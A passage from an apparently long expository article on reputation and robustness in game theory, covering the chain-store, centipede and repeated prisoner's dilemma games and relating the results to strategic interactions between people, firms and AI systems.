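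How small a doubt overturns the prediction depends on the number of towns. For a fixed number of towns, backward induction's outcome survives if the doubt is small enough, but any given doubt overturns it once there are enough towns.

### How much do these results depend on the details?

The chain-store game has other sequential equilibria. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two towns, *b* = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3 that the monopolist is strong. The first entrant enters and even a strong monopolist acquiesces, because the second entrant would take fighting as a sign of weakness. Bayes' rule permits this belief, since neither type fights in this equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson consider the belief unreasonable and require that fighting never lower the monopolist's reputation. Under that condition, all sequential equilibria lead to the same play, except when the prior exactly equals one of the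 thresholds.

They also admit that they made reputation easy to lose. A single acquiescence proves that the monopolist is weak, which makes a clean record very valuable. The monopolist must also care enough about later towns for reputation to matter. If its discount factor is below 1/(*a* + 1), a weak monopolist acquiesces at the first entry, and entrants stay out only if they put the probability that it is strong above *b*.

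Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions with a different kind of doubt. In their model, it is certain that any profit-maximising monopolist would rather share a single market than fight over it. But the entrants allow a small probability, roughly ε, that the monopolist follows a rule of always fighting, and another small probability that it always shares. The ordinary monopolist's costs of fighting and the entrants' alternatives to entry also vary and are private information, so each type of monopolist has a definite best choice and nobody needs to randomise.

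The paper gives a limit on how many entrants would challenge a monopolist that always fights. Suppose an entrant gets 0 if the monopolist fights, 1 if it shares, and at least 0.75 by staying out. Then at most 4 entrants come in if ε is one in a thousand, 9 if one in a million, and 14 if one in a billion. As in Kreps and Wilson's model, this limit does not depend on the number of markets.

Milgrom and Roberts also let ε shrink to zero in a game of fixed length. The monopolist's behaviour approaches what backward induction predicts, since fewer and fewer types of monopolist are willing to fight. The entrants' behaviour does not, because a fight, if one occurs, still deters the next entrant with a probability that stays above zero. The same thing happens at step 3 of the centipede, where a pass that almost never happens still changes A's mind.

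The probability on the sharing rule hardly matters by comparison, because it only encourages some entrant to test the monopolist early. In the equilibrium, even a rare type has a large effect if others gain by imitating it. The lecture notes *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) make the same point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the few players who can only play tit-for-tat have little direct influence but many others imitate them.

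### A player who might be committed to tit-for-tat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players play every round, which makes the equilibrium much harder to find. Without describing it in full, Kreps and colleagues proved that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit that depends on the payoffs and the prior, but not on the length of the game.

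Player A is known to be self-interested, while player B may be committed to tit-for-tat, with prior probability p. As before, in each round both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets *a* and a lone cooperator gets *b*, which is negative. Let n be the number of rounds left and q the probability A currently assigns to B being committed to tit-for-tat. The proof has eight steps.

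1. If it becomes common knowledge that B is self-interested, both players defect in every remaining round and earn 0. This is ordinary backward induction.
2. If A defected in the previous round, a self-interested B defects now. Tit-for-tat would defect here, so cooperating would reveal B's type and bring 0 from then on. Defecting pays more in this round and cannot do worse than 0 afterward.
3. If A cooperated in the previous round, A can expect at least qn + *b* from the rest of the game. A could cooperate until B defects and then defect for ever. Against tit-for-tat this earns n, and against a self-interested B it earns *b* at worst.
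4. If A defected in the previous round, A can expect at least q(n − 1) + 2*b*. Both types of B will defect now, so A learns nothing from this round. By cooperating, A pays *b* once to get back to the situation in step 3.
5. A self-interested B can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3*b* − *a*. B could simply play tit-for-tat throughout, and A's minimum from steps 3 and 4 would still hold. A player using tit-for-tat never finishes more than *a* − *b* behind the opponent, because it answers every defection except possibly the last.
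6. If n is greater than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2q)/q, a self-interested B plays exactly as tit-for-tat would. Defecting against a cooperative A would earn at most *a* now and then 0. Cooperating costs at most −*b* now and keeps the payoff from step 5, which is larger when enough rounds remain. Up to this point the two types pool, and A's belief stays at p.
7. While B is certain to copy A's last move, defecting is expensive for A. Each defection costs A at least 2 − *a* − *b* or 1, whichever is smaller. A also has a guaranteed minimum from cooperating, so A can afford only a limited number of defections. B answers each with one of its own, which doubles the number of affected rounds.
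8. Some equilibria may still contain early defections. But for any such equilibrium there is another that leaves them out and is better for both players. If the players avoid equilibria that they could both improve on, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2p)/p rounds remain.

Writing m for the smaller of 2 − *a* − *b* and 1, the limit from step 7 on the number of rounds with any defection is

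(2*a* − 4*b* + 2p)/p + 2(2*a* − 5*b* + 2p)/(pm).

With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and p = 10%, the first term, for the closing phase of the game, is 72 rounds, and the second, for earlier defections and B's answers to them, is 164. So there are at most 236 rounds with a defection, and in a thousand-round game the players must both cooperate in at least 764. Under step 8, they would cooperate in every round until 73 are left.

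Kreps and colleagues call these bounds loose. When p = 1, A is certain that B plays tit-for-tat, so A should cooperate until the final round and defect only there. With the same payoffs, the formula in step 8 still allows defection in the last ten rounds.

Because the limit is loose, the theorem tells us little about games that people or AI systems are likely to play. With a prior p of 10%, the limit is 236, which rules out nothing in a game of twenty rounds. With a prior of 1%, it rises to 2,306. The limit grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, while the number of towns needed in the chain-store game grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Some of that difference may come from the method of proof. The theorem does establish that, for any fixed p above zero, the players cooperate in nearly every round of a sufficiently long game, even though a self-interested B would gain by defecting in any single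 round.

### Is it enough for A to know the truth?

In all these models, one player is actually unsure what kind of player the other is. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation doesn't require this. Suppose B is self-interested and A knows it, but B isn't sure that A knows. B will then play tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that A is deceived. A isn't deceived but acts as if it were, because this makes A better off too.

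The same thing can happen one level up. A may know that B is self-interested, and B may know that A knows, but A may be unsure that B knows this. A then pretends to be deceived in case B still thinks the deception is working, and B plays along. The same reasoning applies at every higher level. As long as B's self-interest is not common knowledge, both players can rationally cooperate until late in the game. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the same observation about the chain store, where every entrant may know that the monopolist is weak without knowing that the other entrants know.

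A developer could prove to A in private that its AI system is self-interested, but this may not restore backward induction. If the system can't tell whether A has seen the proof, it still has a reason to imitate a cooperative type, and A still has a reason to go along with it.

### Doubts about moves instead of types

A year before these papers, Rosenthal argued that small doubts about individual moves would overturn the chain-store result. Rosenthal's example is a centipede-like game in which both players expect errors, but fewer when more is at stake. If the better of two choices is worth D more than the other, a player makes it with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1.

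At the last move, stopping is worth 1 more than continuing, so the player stops with probability 0.9. The player who moves just before can therefore expect 7.3 from continuing, against 8 from stopping. This difference is only 0.7, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.78. One move earlier, stopping is worth 9 and continuing about 8.66. The probability of continuing grows with each step back through the game and reaches 1 before we get back to the first move.

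This compounding does not depend on reputation. No player imitates another, and a surprising move tells a player nothing about the next one. That fits an opponent who makes unrelated mistakes better than an AI with a persistent fault. Kreps and Wilson credit Rosenthal with first seeing that the paradox came from assuming complete information. They note that the error probabilities are arbitrary, but concede that they did not escape the problem, since they replaced arbitrary assumptions about how entrants behave with arbitrary assumptions about what entrants think possible.

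The result depends on those assumptions. Wolitzky points out that if the unusual monopolist always acquiesced, a small doubt would change nothing, because a weak monopolist has no reason to imitate it. Similarly, if the unusual B in the centipede game always takes, A would still take at step 1, even if A gave that type a probability of 10% or 50%.

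## Does it matter what the AI might want?

The effect of doubt about the other player depends on what that player might be and how likely that possibility is. In some games, even a large doubt about an AI's objectives does not change the backward-induction outcome.

### Payoff doubts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Kreps and colleagues proved their limit on defection for a B who might be committed to tit-for-tat, a rule that single-round payoffs can't explain. They then asked whether doubts about those payoffs could also sustain cooperation. In their second model, a player may "enjoy" mutual cooperation, meaning that the player's payoff from defecting alone, *a*, is below 1. Such a player, called friendly here, prefers to cooperate with a cooperator but still defects against a defector, because 0 is better than the negative payoff *b*.

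If it is common knowledge that A isn't friendly but B might be, both players defect in every round. A defects in the last round whatever has happened before, and a friendly B foresees this and defects as well. By backward induction, both also defect in every earlier round, however likely B is to be friendly.

According to Kreps and colleagues, uncertainty about one player's single-round payoffs cannot sustain cooperation. Suppose B is an AI that maximises the total payoff, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1. B cooperates even if A defects, because that makes the total 0.5 instead of 0. A therefore earns 1.5 a round by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, so A defects throughout, even if A is certain of B's objective. If B plays tit-for-tat instead, B's next move depends on A's last one, which gives A a reason to cooperate. By cooperating in the second-to-last round, A gives up 0.5 but can then earn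 1.5 in the last round by defecting while B still cooperates.

Cooperation can return when each player is unsure what the other wants. Suppose there are two rounds and each player has a 70% chance of being friendly. Friendly players have *a* = 0.5, self-interested players have *a* = 1.5, and *b* is −1 for everyone. In one equilibrium, everyone cooperates in the first round and friendly players cooperate again in the second, where they expect 0.4 from cooperating and 0.35 from defecting. A self-interested player cooperates in the first round to hide its type. If it defected then, it would gain 0.5 immediately but lose a 70% chance of getting 1.5 in the second round.

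In another equilibrium of the same game, everyone defects in both rounds, including the friendly players, because each expects the other to defect.

Kreps and colleagues report the same pattern in long games where each player sees a small probability that the other is friendly. There is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds and treat any earlier defection as proof of self-interest. But cooperation is not guaranteed, even if each player is certain that the other is friendly. They call this cooperation "boot-strapping", since each player cooperates only because they expect the other to. In contrast, the possibility that a player is using tit-for-tat limits defection in every sequential equilibrium.

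Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, showed that doubts about payoffs can have a larger effect if some types don't know their own payoffs. They constructed a type that maximises the sum of its single-round payoffs. For this type, tit-for-tat is the only plan that survives repeated elimination of plans that are never best replies. The type believes its actions affect its own payoff only if it faces one of several very unlikely opponents, so its beliefs about those opponents determine how it plays. An AI unsure what its operator wants might loosely fit this description, though the beliefs involved are intricate. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open whether the construction works when all players know their own payoffs.

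The construction also needs payoffs that differ substantially from those of the prisoner's dilemma. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, their argument implies that both players defect in every round, however many rounds there are, if it is common knowledge that each true payoff differs from the stated one by less than 0.25.

### A generous or hostile AI in the centipede

In the centipede game, doubt about B's objectives alone is enough. Suppose B is either self-interested or a maximiser of the total payoff. The maximiser passes at steps 2 and 4 and would take at step 6. It differs from the always-passing type only at step 6, which play never reaches because A takes at step 5. A self-interested B has the same reason to imitate either type, so the threshold is again 5/77, or about 6.5%.

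In the centipede game, doubt about B's objectives can give A a reason to pass, because taking ends the game. If A takes 30 at step 1, A can't benefit from B's generosity later. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, A can exploit a generous AI in one round and do it again in the next.

B's degree of generosity matters too. Suppose the possible alternative to a self-interested B is a type that puts weight δ on A's payoff.

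| Weight δ | This type passes at | A should pass at step 1 if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | Neither step 2 nor step 4 | No probability is enough |
| Between 3/7 and 7/11 | Step 2 only | 1/7 (14.3%) |
| Above 7/11 | Steps 2 and 4 | 5/77 (6.5%) |

In the middle row, nobody passes at step 4, so A takes at step 3 and a self-interested B has no reason to imitate a generous one. To change A's first move, a mildly generous type must therefore be more than twice as likely as a very generous type would need to be.

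B could also be hostile, with probability h, and want A's payoff to be as low as possible. A hostile B takes at step 2, which leaves A with 20, because A would get at least 40 if play continued. The threshold for p, the probability that B maximises the total payoff, stays at 5/77 even if h is large.

A self-interested B passes at step 2 just often enough to bring A's belief after a pass to 5/11. This requires the probability that B is self-interested and passes to be 6p/5. When hostile types replace some of the self-interested ones, the remaining self-interested types pass more often and this probability stays the same. With p at 10%, for example, raising h from zero to 50% increases a self-interested B's probability of passing from 2/15 to 3/10. B still passes at step 2 in 22% of games, so A's average payoff from passing at step 1 doesn't change.

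This stops working when too few self-interested types are left to imitate the total-maximising ones. At the threshold, total-maximising types have a probability of 5/77 and their self-interested imitators add 6/77, for a total of 1/7. The threshold therefore stays at 5/77 until h exceeds 6/7. Above that, every self-interested B passes at step 2 and the threshold becomes (2h − 1)/11, which rises to 1/13 (7.7%) when no self-interested types remain.

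A hostile B does so little harm because its worst move is the one a self-interested B would usually make anyway. If B could also destroy the pot at step 2, leaving both players with nothing, only a hostile B would do so. The threshold would then be (10 + 20h)/154, which is 7.8% when h is 10% and 13% when h is 50%, so if A had no idea what h was, it might prefer the guaranteed 30.

### When each side doubts the other

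An AI may be just as unsure about the person or firm it faces. Kreps and Wilson analyse this situation in a chain-store game where one monopolist repeatedly meets the same entrant. The entrant may be strong, meaning that its *b* is above 1, so it gains by entering even if the monopolist fights. Let p be the entrant's probability that the monopolist is strong, and q the monopolist's probability that the entrant is strong.

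Strong players never back down, so anyone who does must be weak. Once the entrant stays out, it has shown that it is weak, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the monopolist is strong. The entrant then keeps staying out until near the end. If the monopolist acquiesces first, the entrant comes in every time from then on. A weak player must therefore choose how long to hold out, as in a war of attrition, where continuing hurts both sides and whoever lasts longer wins.

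Kreps and Wilson solve the game in continuous time. A weak monopolist loses 1 per unit of time while the fight lasts, but earns *at* if the entrant gives in with *t* units of time left. It is willing to fight on only if the entrant gives in at a rate of 1/(*at*), which makes the expected gain equal to the loss. A weak entrant loses 1 − *b* per unit of time and earns *bt* if the monopolist gives in, so the monopolist must give in at a rate of (1 − *b*)/(*bt*).

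As long as neither player gives in, both reputations grow, and they have to reach certainty at the same moment. This requires q = p^c, where c = *b*/((1 − *b*)*a*). If the initial beliefs don't satisfy this equation, one of the weak players gives in immediately with just enough probability that, if that player doesn't give in, the updated beliefs satisfy it.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1/2 for the weak entrant, *c* is 1/2 and the beliefs balance when *q* is the square root of *p*. The table shows what happens over 20 units of time when *p* is 10%.

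| q | At the start | Weak monopolist's expected payoff | Weak entrant's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Entrant stays out | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | Entrant gives in with probability 68% | 27.4 | 0 |
| 31.6% | Both hold out | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Monopolist gives in with probability 60% | 0 | 6 |

The monopolist's initial reputation is the same in every row, but it is worth 40 in the first and nothing in the third. In the second and third rows, a fight can last up to 18 of the 20 units. The size of the doubts matters less than the balance between them. If p and q are both one in a million, the entrant almost always gives in at once, and a weak monopolist still earns 99.9% of the full 40.

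A fight like this also requires that both sides can gain from a reputation. Kreps and Wilson considered a series of entrants with the same payoffs, who each play once. If the entrants are weak, the first one nearly always stays out, because it would suffer the losses from a fight that could only benefit later entrants. For the same reason, somebody who deals with an AI system once has little reason to test its toughness, while a firm that negotiates with it every week might have reason to.

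### Can the right type support any outcome?

In 1982 Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get any result by choosing the small doubt cleverly, and warned that "nothing in the theory of games" would help with the choice. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of that suspicion for two-player repeated games.

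A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin consider any achievable pair of average payoffs above the two reservation values, and any small probability ε. They show that there is a behavioural type such that, if each player has probability ε of being that type, a long enough game has a sequential equilibrium with average payoffs within ε of that pair.

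For example, an analyst might want a pattern of play that regularly favors B over A. Both players cooperate for three rounds, then A cooperates while B defects, and the cycle repeats. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, A averages 0.5 a round and B averages 1.125, which is more than B would get from constant cooperation. The analyst assumes a 10% chance that each player is a type that follows this pattern until either player departs from it, then defects forever.

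An ordinary A who abandons the pattern gets at most 1.5 and then nothing. An ordinary A who keeps to it risks losing at most 2 if B is ordinary and abandons it first, but earns an average of 0.5 a round if B is the behavioural type. With more than 50 rounds to go, keeping to the pattern is better. The same is true for B, so in a long game two ordinary players follow the pattern nearly all the time. Fudenberg and Maskin need a more elaborate type for outcomes that are worse for some player than the ordinary one-round equilibrium. This type punishes departures from the pattern for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to it.

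A doubt of this size can support almost anything because the analyst can choose the type in the theorem to fit the outcome. Once the types are fixed, the theory can make sharp predictions, as it does for the strong monopolist or a possible tit-for-tat player.

Short games also leave less room for choice. In the six-move centipede, suppose it is common knowledge that A is self-interested. Then, whatever the unusual types of B are, A passes at step 1 only if their total probability is at least 5/77. A self-interested B passes at step 2 only if A might pass at step 3, and A passes at step 3 only if at least 5/11 of the Bs who passed would pass again. The Bs who would pass again must all be unusual types, so the chance of a pass at step 2 is at most 11/5 of the unusual types' total probability. If that total is below 5/77, the chance is too low for A to pass at step 1.

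The exact set of types also matters less if a patient player meets a series of opponents who each care only about their own encounter. Weinstein and Yildiz describe a 1989 result by Fudenberg and David Levine for this case. Suppose one possible type of the patient player always plays the action that the ordinary type would most like to be committed to. Then, in every equilibrium, the ordinary type earns nearly as much as if it were committed to that action. An AI system that serves many one-time customers may be in this position.

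Elsewhere, the choice of types needs evidence. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves suggest judging an equilibrium by the kind of irrationality it requires. Tit-for-tat has some support because it is simple and won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A type that demands a tribute every fourth round would need specific evidence, such as a record of the AI doing this or instructions from its operator. Researchers have begun to collect records of play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tracked 25 models as a known last round approached.

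Weinstein and Yildiz show that a model with committed types and a model with unusual payoffs and beliefs can predict almost the same distribution of play, so records from one game may not distinguish them. Either model will do for predicting more play of the same game, but the choice between them matters when the payoffs change.

### Doubt about when the game ends

Players who know each other's objectives may still be unsure how long the game will last. That uncertainty alone doesn't help them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if a latest possible round is common knowledge, because backward induction can start from that round.

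Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) shows that a small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds, T, makes cooperation possible in equilibrium if the game is long enough. The players always know T to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, know that the other knows it, and so on for εT levels, which is ten levels in a game of 1,000 rounds with ε at 1%. Roughly speaking, backward induction requires another level of knowledge for each round it goes back, so the levels run out long before it reaches the first round. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin is a single round, and the result covers any achievable outcome above the reservation values in any game.

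*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) gives a more intuitive example. Two partners each know the round in which they will leave, but not when the other will, and the game ends when the first one leaves. In each round, a partner who works loses P and the other gains R, which is larger than P. Suppose the leaving dates are independent. A partner with two rounds left knows that the end is near but thinks the other probably doesn't. Working now keeps the other working in the final round, so it is worthwhile if the other's date is later with probability at least P/R. Both partners can then work until the final round, when only the one who is leaving shirks.

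This simple strategy fails if the dates are too likely to coincide. When R is three times P, it works only if the probability that the dates are tied together is below one half. But Salmi proves that cooperation for most of the game is possible even when a common date is nearly certain, if the game is likely to be long. The partners then randomise as their dates approach, much as B does at step 2 of the centipede, although neither could be a behavioural type. As with two-sided payoff doubts, cooperation is not guaranteed, because shirking in every round is still an equilibrium.

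A researcher has to establish what an AI knew about the last round before comparing its play with backward induction. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own benchmark on this point in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had language models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, and their first release judged the models' cooperation against the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. But the prompts gave only the current round number and nothing about the length of the game. The models' cooperation rates, which averaged between 89% and 95% through round 15, therefore did not contradict backward induction. The first release had also described the length as random, with an upper limit the players knew. If that limit had really been common knowledge, the original comparison would have been correct.

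## Which predictions survive every small doubt?

In the models so far, the analyst chose the unusual types, such as a B that always passes or a player committed to tit-for-tat. A stricter test allows every doubt that is small enough and keeps only the predictions that hold in all the resulting games. Which predictions survive depends on how we define "small" and whether we assume the players predict each other correctly.

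### Doubts about doubts

A first-order belief is a belief about the payoffs. A second-order belief is about the payoffs and the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on. A player can have doubts at any of these levels.

Kreps and colleagues used a chain of possible states to show this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their four-state version, B is committed to tit-for-tat only in state 1.

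| State | B is | A thinks the state may be | B thinks the state may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committed to tit-for-tat | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Self-interested | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Self-interested | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Self-interested | 3 or 4 | 4 |

State 4 has a probability close to one. In that state, A knows that B is self-interested, because B is self-interested in both states that A considers possible. B knows that A knows this. But A thinks the state may be 3. In state 3, B would think it may be 2, and in state 2, A would think it may be 1. This remote possibility keeps both players cooperating until late in a long game.

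A game can therefore be close to the stated one in two senses. The payoffs may be as stated with probability close to 1, or the players' beliefs may match the stated game up to some high order and differ only at higher orders.

### Small doubts in equilibrium

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, used the first sense. They keep the game tree fixed and let chance pick one of several versions of the payoffs at the start. Each player may learn something about which version it is. A sequence of such games approaches the original if the following conditions hold:

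- The number of versions and the size of the payoffs stay within fixed limits.
- The payoffs in the main version approach the original payoffs.
- The probability of the main version approaches one.

Without the limit on payoffs, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff could change what every player wants to do from the start.

Fudenberg and colleagues then ask which equilibria an analyst could safely reject. They would keep any equilibrium that is the limit of strict equilibria in nearby games. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by switching to a plan that leads to different results. Every Nash equilibrium without randomising passes this test, including those that rest on threats that would be foolish to carry out.

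Suppose that in the chain-store game with one town, there is a small probability ε that the monopolist would do better by fighting and the entrant would gain from entering even if it met a fight. Only the entrant knows whether this is the case. If the entrant comes in only when it is, the monopolist learns from the entry that its own payoffs are unusual, and it fights. The prospect of a fight keeps the entrant out in the ordinary case, however small ε is. An AI that is unsure what its operator wants could be in the monopolist's position if the firms it deals with know more about the operator's business than it does.

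The threat fails if players know their own payoffs, because an ordinary monopolist then knows that acquiescing is better. But some equilibria that are not subgame-perfect still survive. If a player makes one move that the equilibrium rules out, the others may infer that the player has unusual payoffs and will make more such moves. When the players' types are independent, the surviving equilibria are, up to small changes in payoffs, those in which each player's plan remains a best reply when the others have a small chance of following any other plan.

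With three or more players, types may also be linked, and Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this could happen because players went to the same school or had similar teachers. Two AI agents built on the same model would be more closely linked than that, so a surprising move by one could reasonably change what a third player expects from the other.

This approach fixes the game and shrinks the doubt to zero, so only outcomes of Nash equilibria in the original game can survive. Every Nash equilibrium of the six-move centipede ends at step 1, and every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to constant defection, so both predictions survive if the doubt is small enough. The 1982 papers instead fix the doubt and lengthen the game. The two approaches are consistent because overturning the prediction requires a minimum amount of doubt at every length, and that minimum shrinks as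 the game gets longer.

### Small doubts when players can mispredict each other

Equilibrium assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's plan. A person who meets an AI system for the first time may have little basis for anticipating its plan. In *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) drop this assumption but keep the small doubts about payoffs.

A standard elimination method repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies, which leads to the backward-induction outcome in the centipede game. If nearly all types have the stated payoffs but a few may not, only the first round of weak deletion is still justified. After that, the analyst may delete only strictly dominated strategies. This is the same as Ben-Porath's procedure, so the six-move centipede can end at any of steps 1 to 5.

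Treating the last four moves of the six-move centipede as a separate game shows the limit of the method. The table gives the payoffs to A and B.

| | B takes at step 4 | B passes at step 4, takes at step 6 | B passes at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A takes at step 3** | (90, 30) | (90, 30) | (90, 30) |
| **A passes at step 3, takes at step 5** | (40, 120) | (150, 50) | (150, 50) |
| **A passes at both** | (40, 120) | (60, 180) | (0, 0) |

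The first round deletes the plan of passing at both steps, for A and for B. B can then either take at step 4 or wait until step 6. Taking at step 4 is better if A passes at step 3 (120 against 50), but the two plans tie if A takes there, so waiting is weakly but not strictly dominated. A second round of weak deletion would remove waiting, and A would then take at step 3. Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure does not allow that second round, so A may pass at step 3.

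A small doubt can break this tie. Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A always passes, and is sure that a self-interested A would take at step 3. If A passes there, B concludes that A always passes, so B passes at step 4, hoping to collect 180 at step 6. A self-interested A who foresees this passes at step 3 and takes 150 at step 5.

The argument works even if the chance is one in a million, because B is wrong about A's plan. In an equilibrium, if a self-interested A usually passed at step 3, B would know this. B would learn little about A's type from a pass and would take at step 4.

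If the game began at step 4, the small doubt would make no difference. The first round of elimination would remove A's plan to pass at step 5, and B would then strictly prefer 120 to 50. Dekel and Fudenberg find a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where constant defection survives small doubts when the game is played twice but not when it is played three times.

They assume that players know their own payoffs. If players could also learn about their own payoffs from each other's moves, even the first round of weak deletion would not be justified.

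### Beliefs that agree up to a high order

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz used the second sense of closeness, in which beliefs match the stated game up to some order. Their theorem is about rationalizable actions, the actions left after repeatedly deleting every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions.

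They illustrate it with a game that Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1989. Two players each decide whether to attack. Each gets 0.4 if both attack, a lone attacker gets −0.6, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. Attacking and not attacking are both rationalizable.

Now suppose the payoffs are equally likely to be these or a worse set, under which neither player ever gains by attacking. Only player 1 learns which set applies. If it is the better set, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, and the two computers automatically confirm every message they receive. Each message has an even chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

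If player 2 has received nothing, the payoffs are bad with probability 2/3, so player 2 doesn't attack. If player 1 has sent a message and received no reply, the probability that the message never arrived is 2/3. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 not to attack with at least that probability, so the expected payoff from attacking is at most −0.27. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After a hundred messages, the players know that the payoffs are good, know that they both know, and so on for many levels, yet not attacking is still the only rationalizable choice.

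If we replace the bad payoffs with very good ones, under which attacking is always the better choice, then by the same argument attacking is the only rationalizable choice. Beliefs that look almost identical to common knowledge can therefore lead to either action.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. If an action is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many types, there is a player with almost the same beliefs, up to any order we choose, for whom it is the only rationalizable action. An analyst who can't check beliefs at every order therefore can't safely rule out any rationalizable action.

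This example is close to the original game in one sense but not the other, because the stated payoffs had a probability of only one half before the messages began. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require this initial probability to be close to one. Under that requirement, they find nearby games that select not attacking, but none that select attacking. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that in many situations there was no earlier stage at which the players agreed on probabilities, and the players have only their current beliefs. That seems a fair description of a firm that starts dealing with an unfamiliar AI.

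### Why a game tree needs a different theorem

The theorem assumes "richness", meaning that for every action, some possible payoffs make it strictly better than every other action, whatever the opponent does. This assumption fails in a fixed game tree. In the centipede, A could plan to pass at step 1 and take at step 3, or to pass at steps 1 and 3 and take at step 5. If B takes at step 2, both plans lead to the same result, so no payoffs could make either plan strictly better than the other whatever B does.

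Weinstein and Yildiz suggested adding a small chance that each move goes wrong, so that play could reach every position. Two papers extended the theorem without this device. Chen (2012), in *A structure theorem for rationalizability in the normal form of dynamic games*, proves the theorem for any finite game with perfect recall and suitably rich payoffs, if the players have no relevant knowledge of those payoffs. Chen concludes that the order of moves does not help narrow the prediction without some restriction on what players know about payoffs.

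*Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* (Penta, 2012) allows players to have any information about payoffs and finds that, in games with several moves, the robust predictions depend on that information. An earlier version, *Higher Order Beliefs in Dynamic Environments* (Penta, 2009), explains why: after a surprise, players can abandon something they were certain of, but not something they know. Penta's solution requires each player to choose optimally throughout the game, but requires common certainty of this only at the start. If the players know their own payoffs, it matches Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure.

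In the six-move centipede, Chen's and Penta's assumptions both allow the same endings as that procedure, and no sharper prediction is robust if the payoffs are rich enough. A can have beliefs that match common knowledge up to the hundredth order and still have only one rationalizable plan, which is to pass twice and take 150 at step 5.

### What if some objectives are impossible?

Richness is a strong assumption because it allows every possible objective, including ones that an AI's developer may have good reason to exclude. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) drops this assumption and starts from any finite list of possible payoffs, together with what each player knows about them. The list is common knowledge. A player may initially assign zero probability to a payoff on the list but can reconsider it after a surprise.

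Wang calls Penta's solution weak rationalizability and finds exactly when the structure theorem holds for it. Every strategy that is rationalizable for some type must be the only rationalizable strategy for some type with the same information about payoffs. A weaker condition, that every set of rationalizable strategies cont{}ain at least one strategy that meets this requirement, guarantees a unique prediction for nearly all possible beliefs.

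One of Wang's examples shows how the list affects the prediction. An AI moves first. It can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. If it continues, it chooses left or right, and the other player does the same without seeing the AI's choice. If they match, both get 3. If they don't, the other player gets 0, while the AI gets ω if it chose left and −ω if it chose right. At the start, both are commonly certain that ω is 0.

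| Values of ω on the list | What is robust |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any selection from the rationalizable strategies |
| 0 and 4 | Both players go left |
| 0, 4 and −4 | Nothing narrower than the full set of rationalizable strategies |

When ω can only be 0, no nearby beliefs can upset a prediction. Adding 4 as a possible value introduces an AI that always does best by going left. A player who expects to face this AI also goes left, as does an AI with ω = 0 that thinks the other player expects this, and so on through higher orders of belief. Adding −4 as well creates a matching chain of reasons to go right, which did not exist before. An AI that gives even odds to facing an opponent who goes left or one who goes right prefers to stop, since continuing is worth only 1.5. Adding possible objectives can therefore make the robust prediction sharper or less sharp, depending on which ones are added.

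Wang also proves that strong rationalizability, the solution based on strong belief in rationality, is robust for any finite model of the players' initial beliefs, meaning that it excludes nothing it would allow for players with nearly the same beliefs. But it may exclude no more than weak rationalizability does. If every strategy is best under some payoffs on the list, a player can explain any surprising move as rational and so can't use it to rule anything out.

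Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, agree that strong rationalizability is robust to small changes in initial beliefs. But they also let the players disagree about the list itself, and these disagreements persist whatever happens in the game. A may consider only the stated payoffs possible, think that B does too, and so on, with a disagreement appearing only at some high order of belief. Strong rationalizability is not robust to such disagreements, however small.

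The reason is that A's move may be rational given A's list but have no rational explanation on the list B attributes to A. Strong belief in rationality then does not restrict what B expects from A, and A can exploit this by deliberately appearing irrational.

Backward rationalizability, a version of backward induction for players who are unsure of the payoffs, is robust even to disagreements about the list. Like belief in future rationality, it doesn't require players to explain past moves. In the six-move centipede, the argument for taking needs only four links of knowledge, so disagreements that begin at a much higher order can't affect it. But in the games of 1982, the argument needs more links as the game gets longer.

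### What would narrowing an AI's objectives buy?

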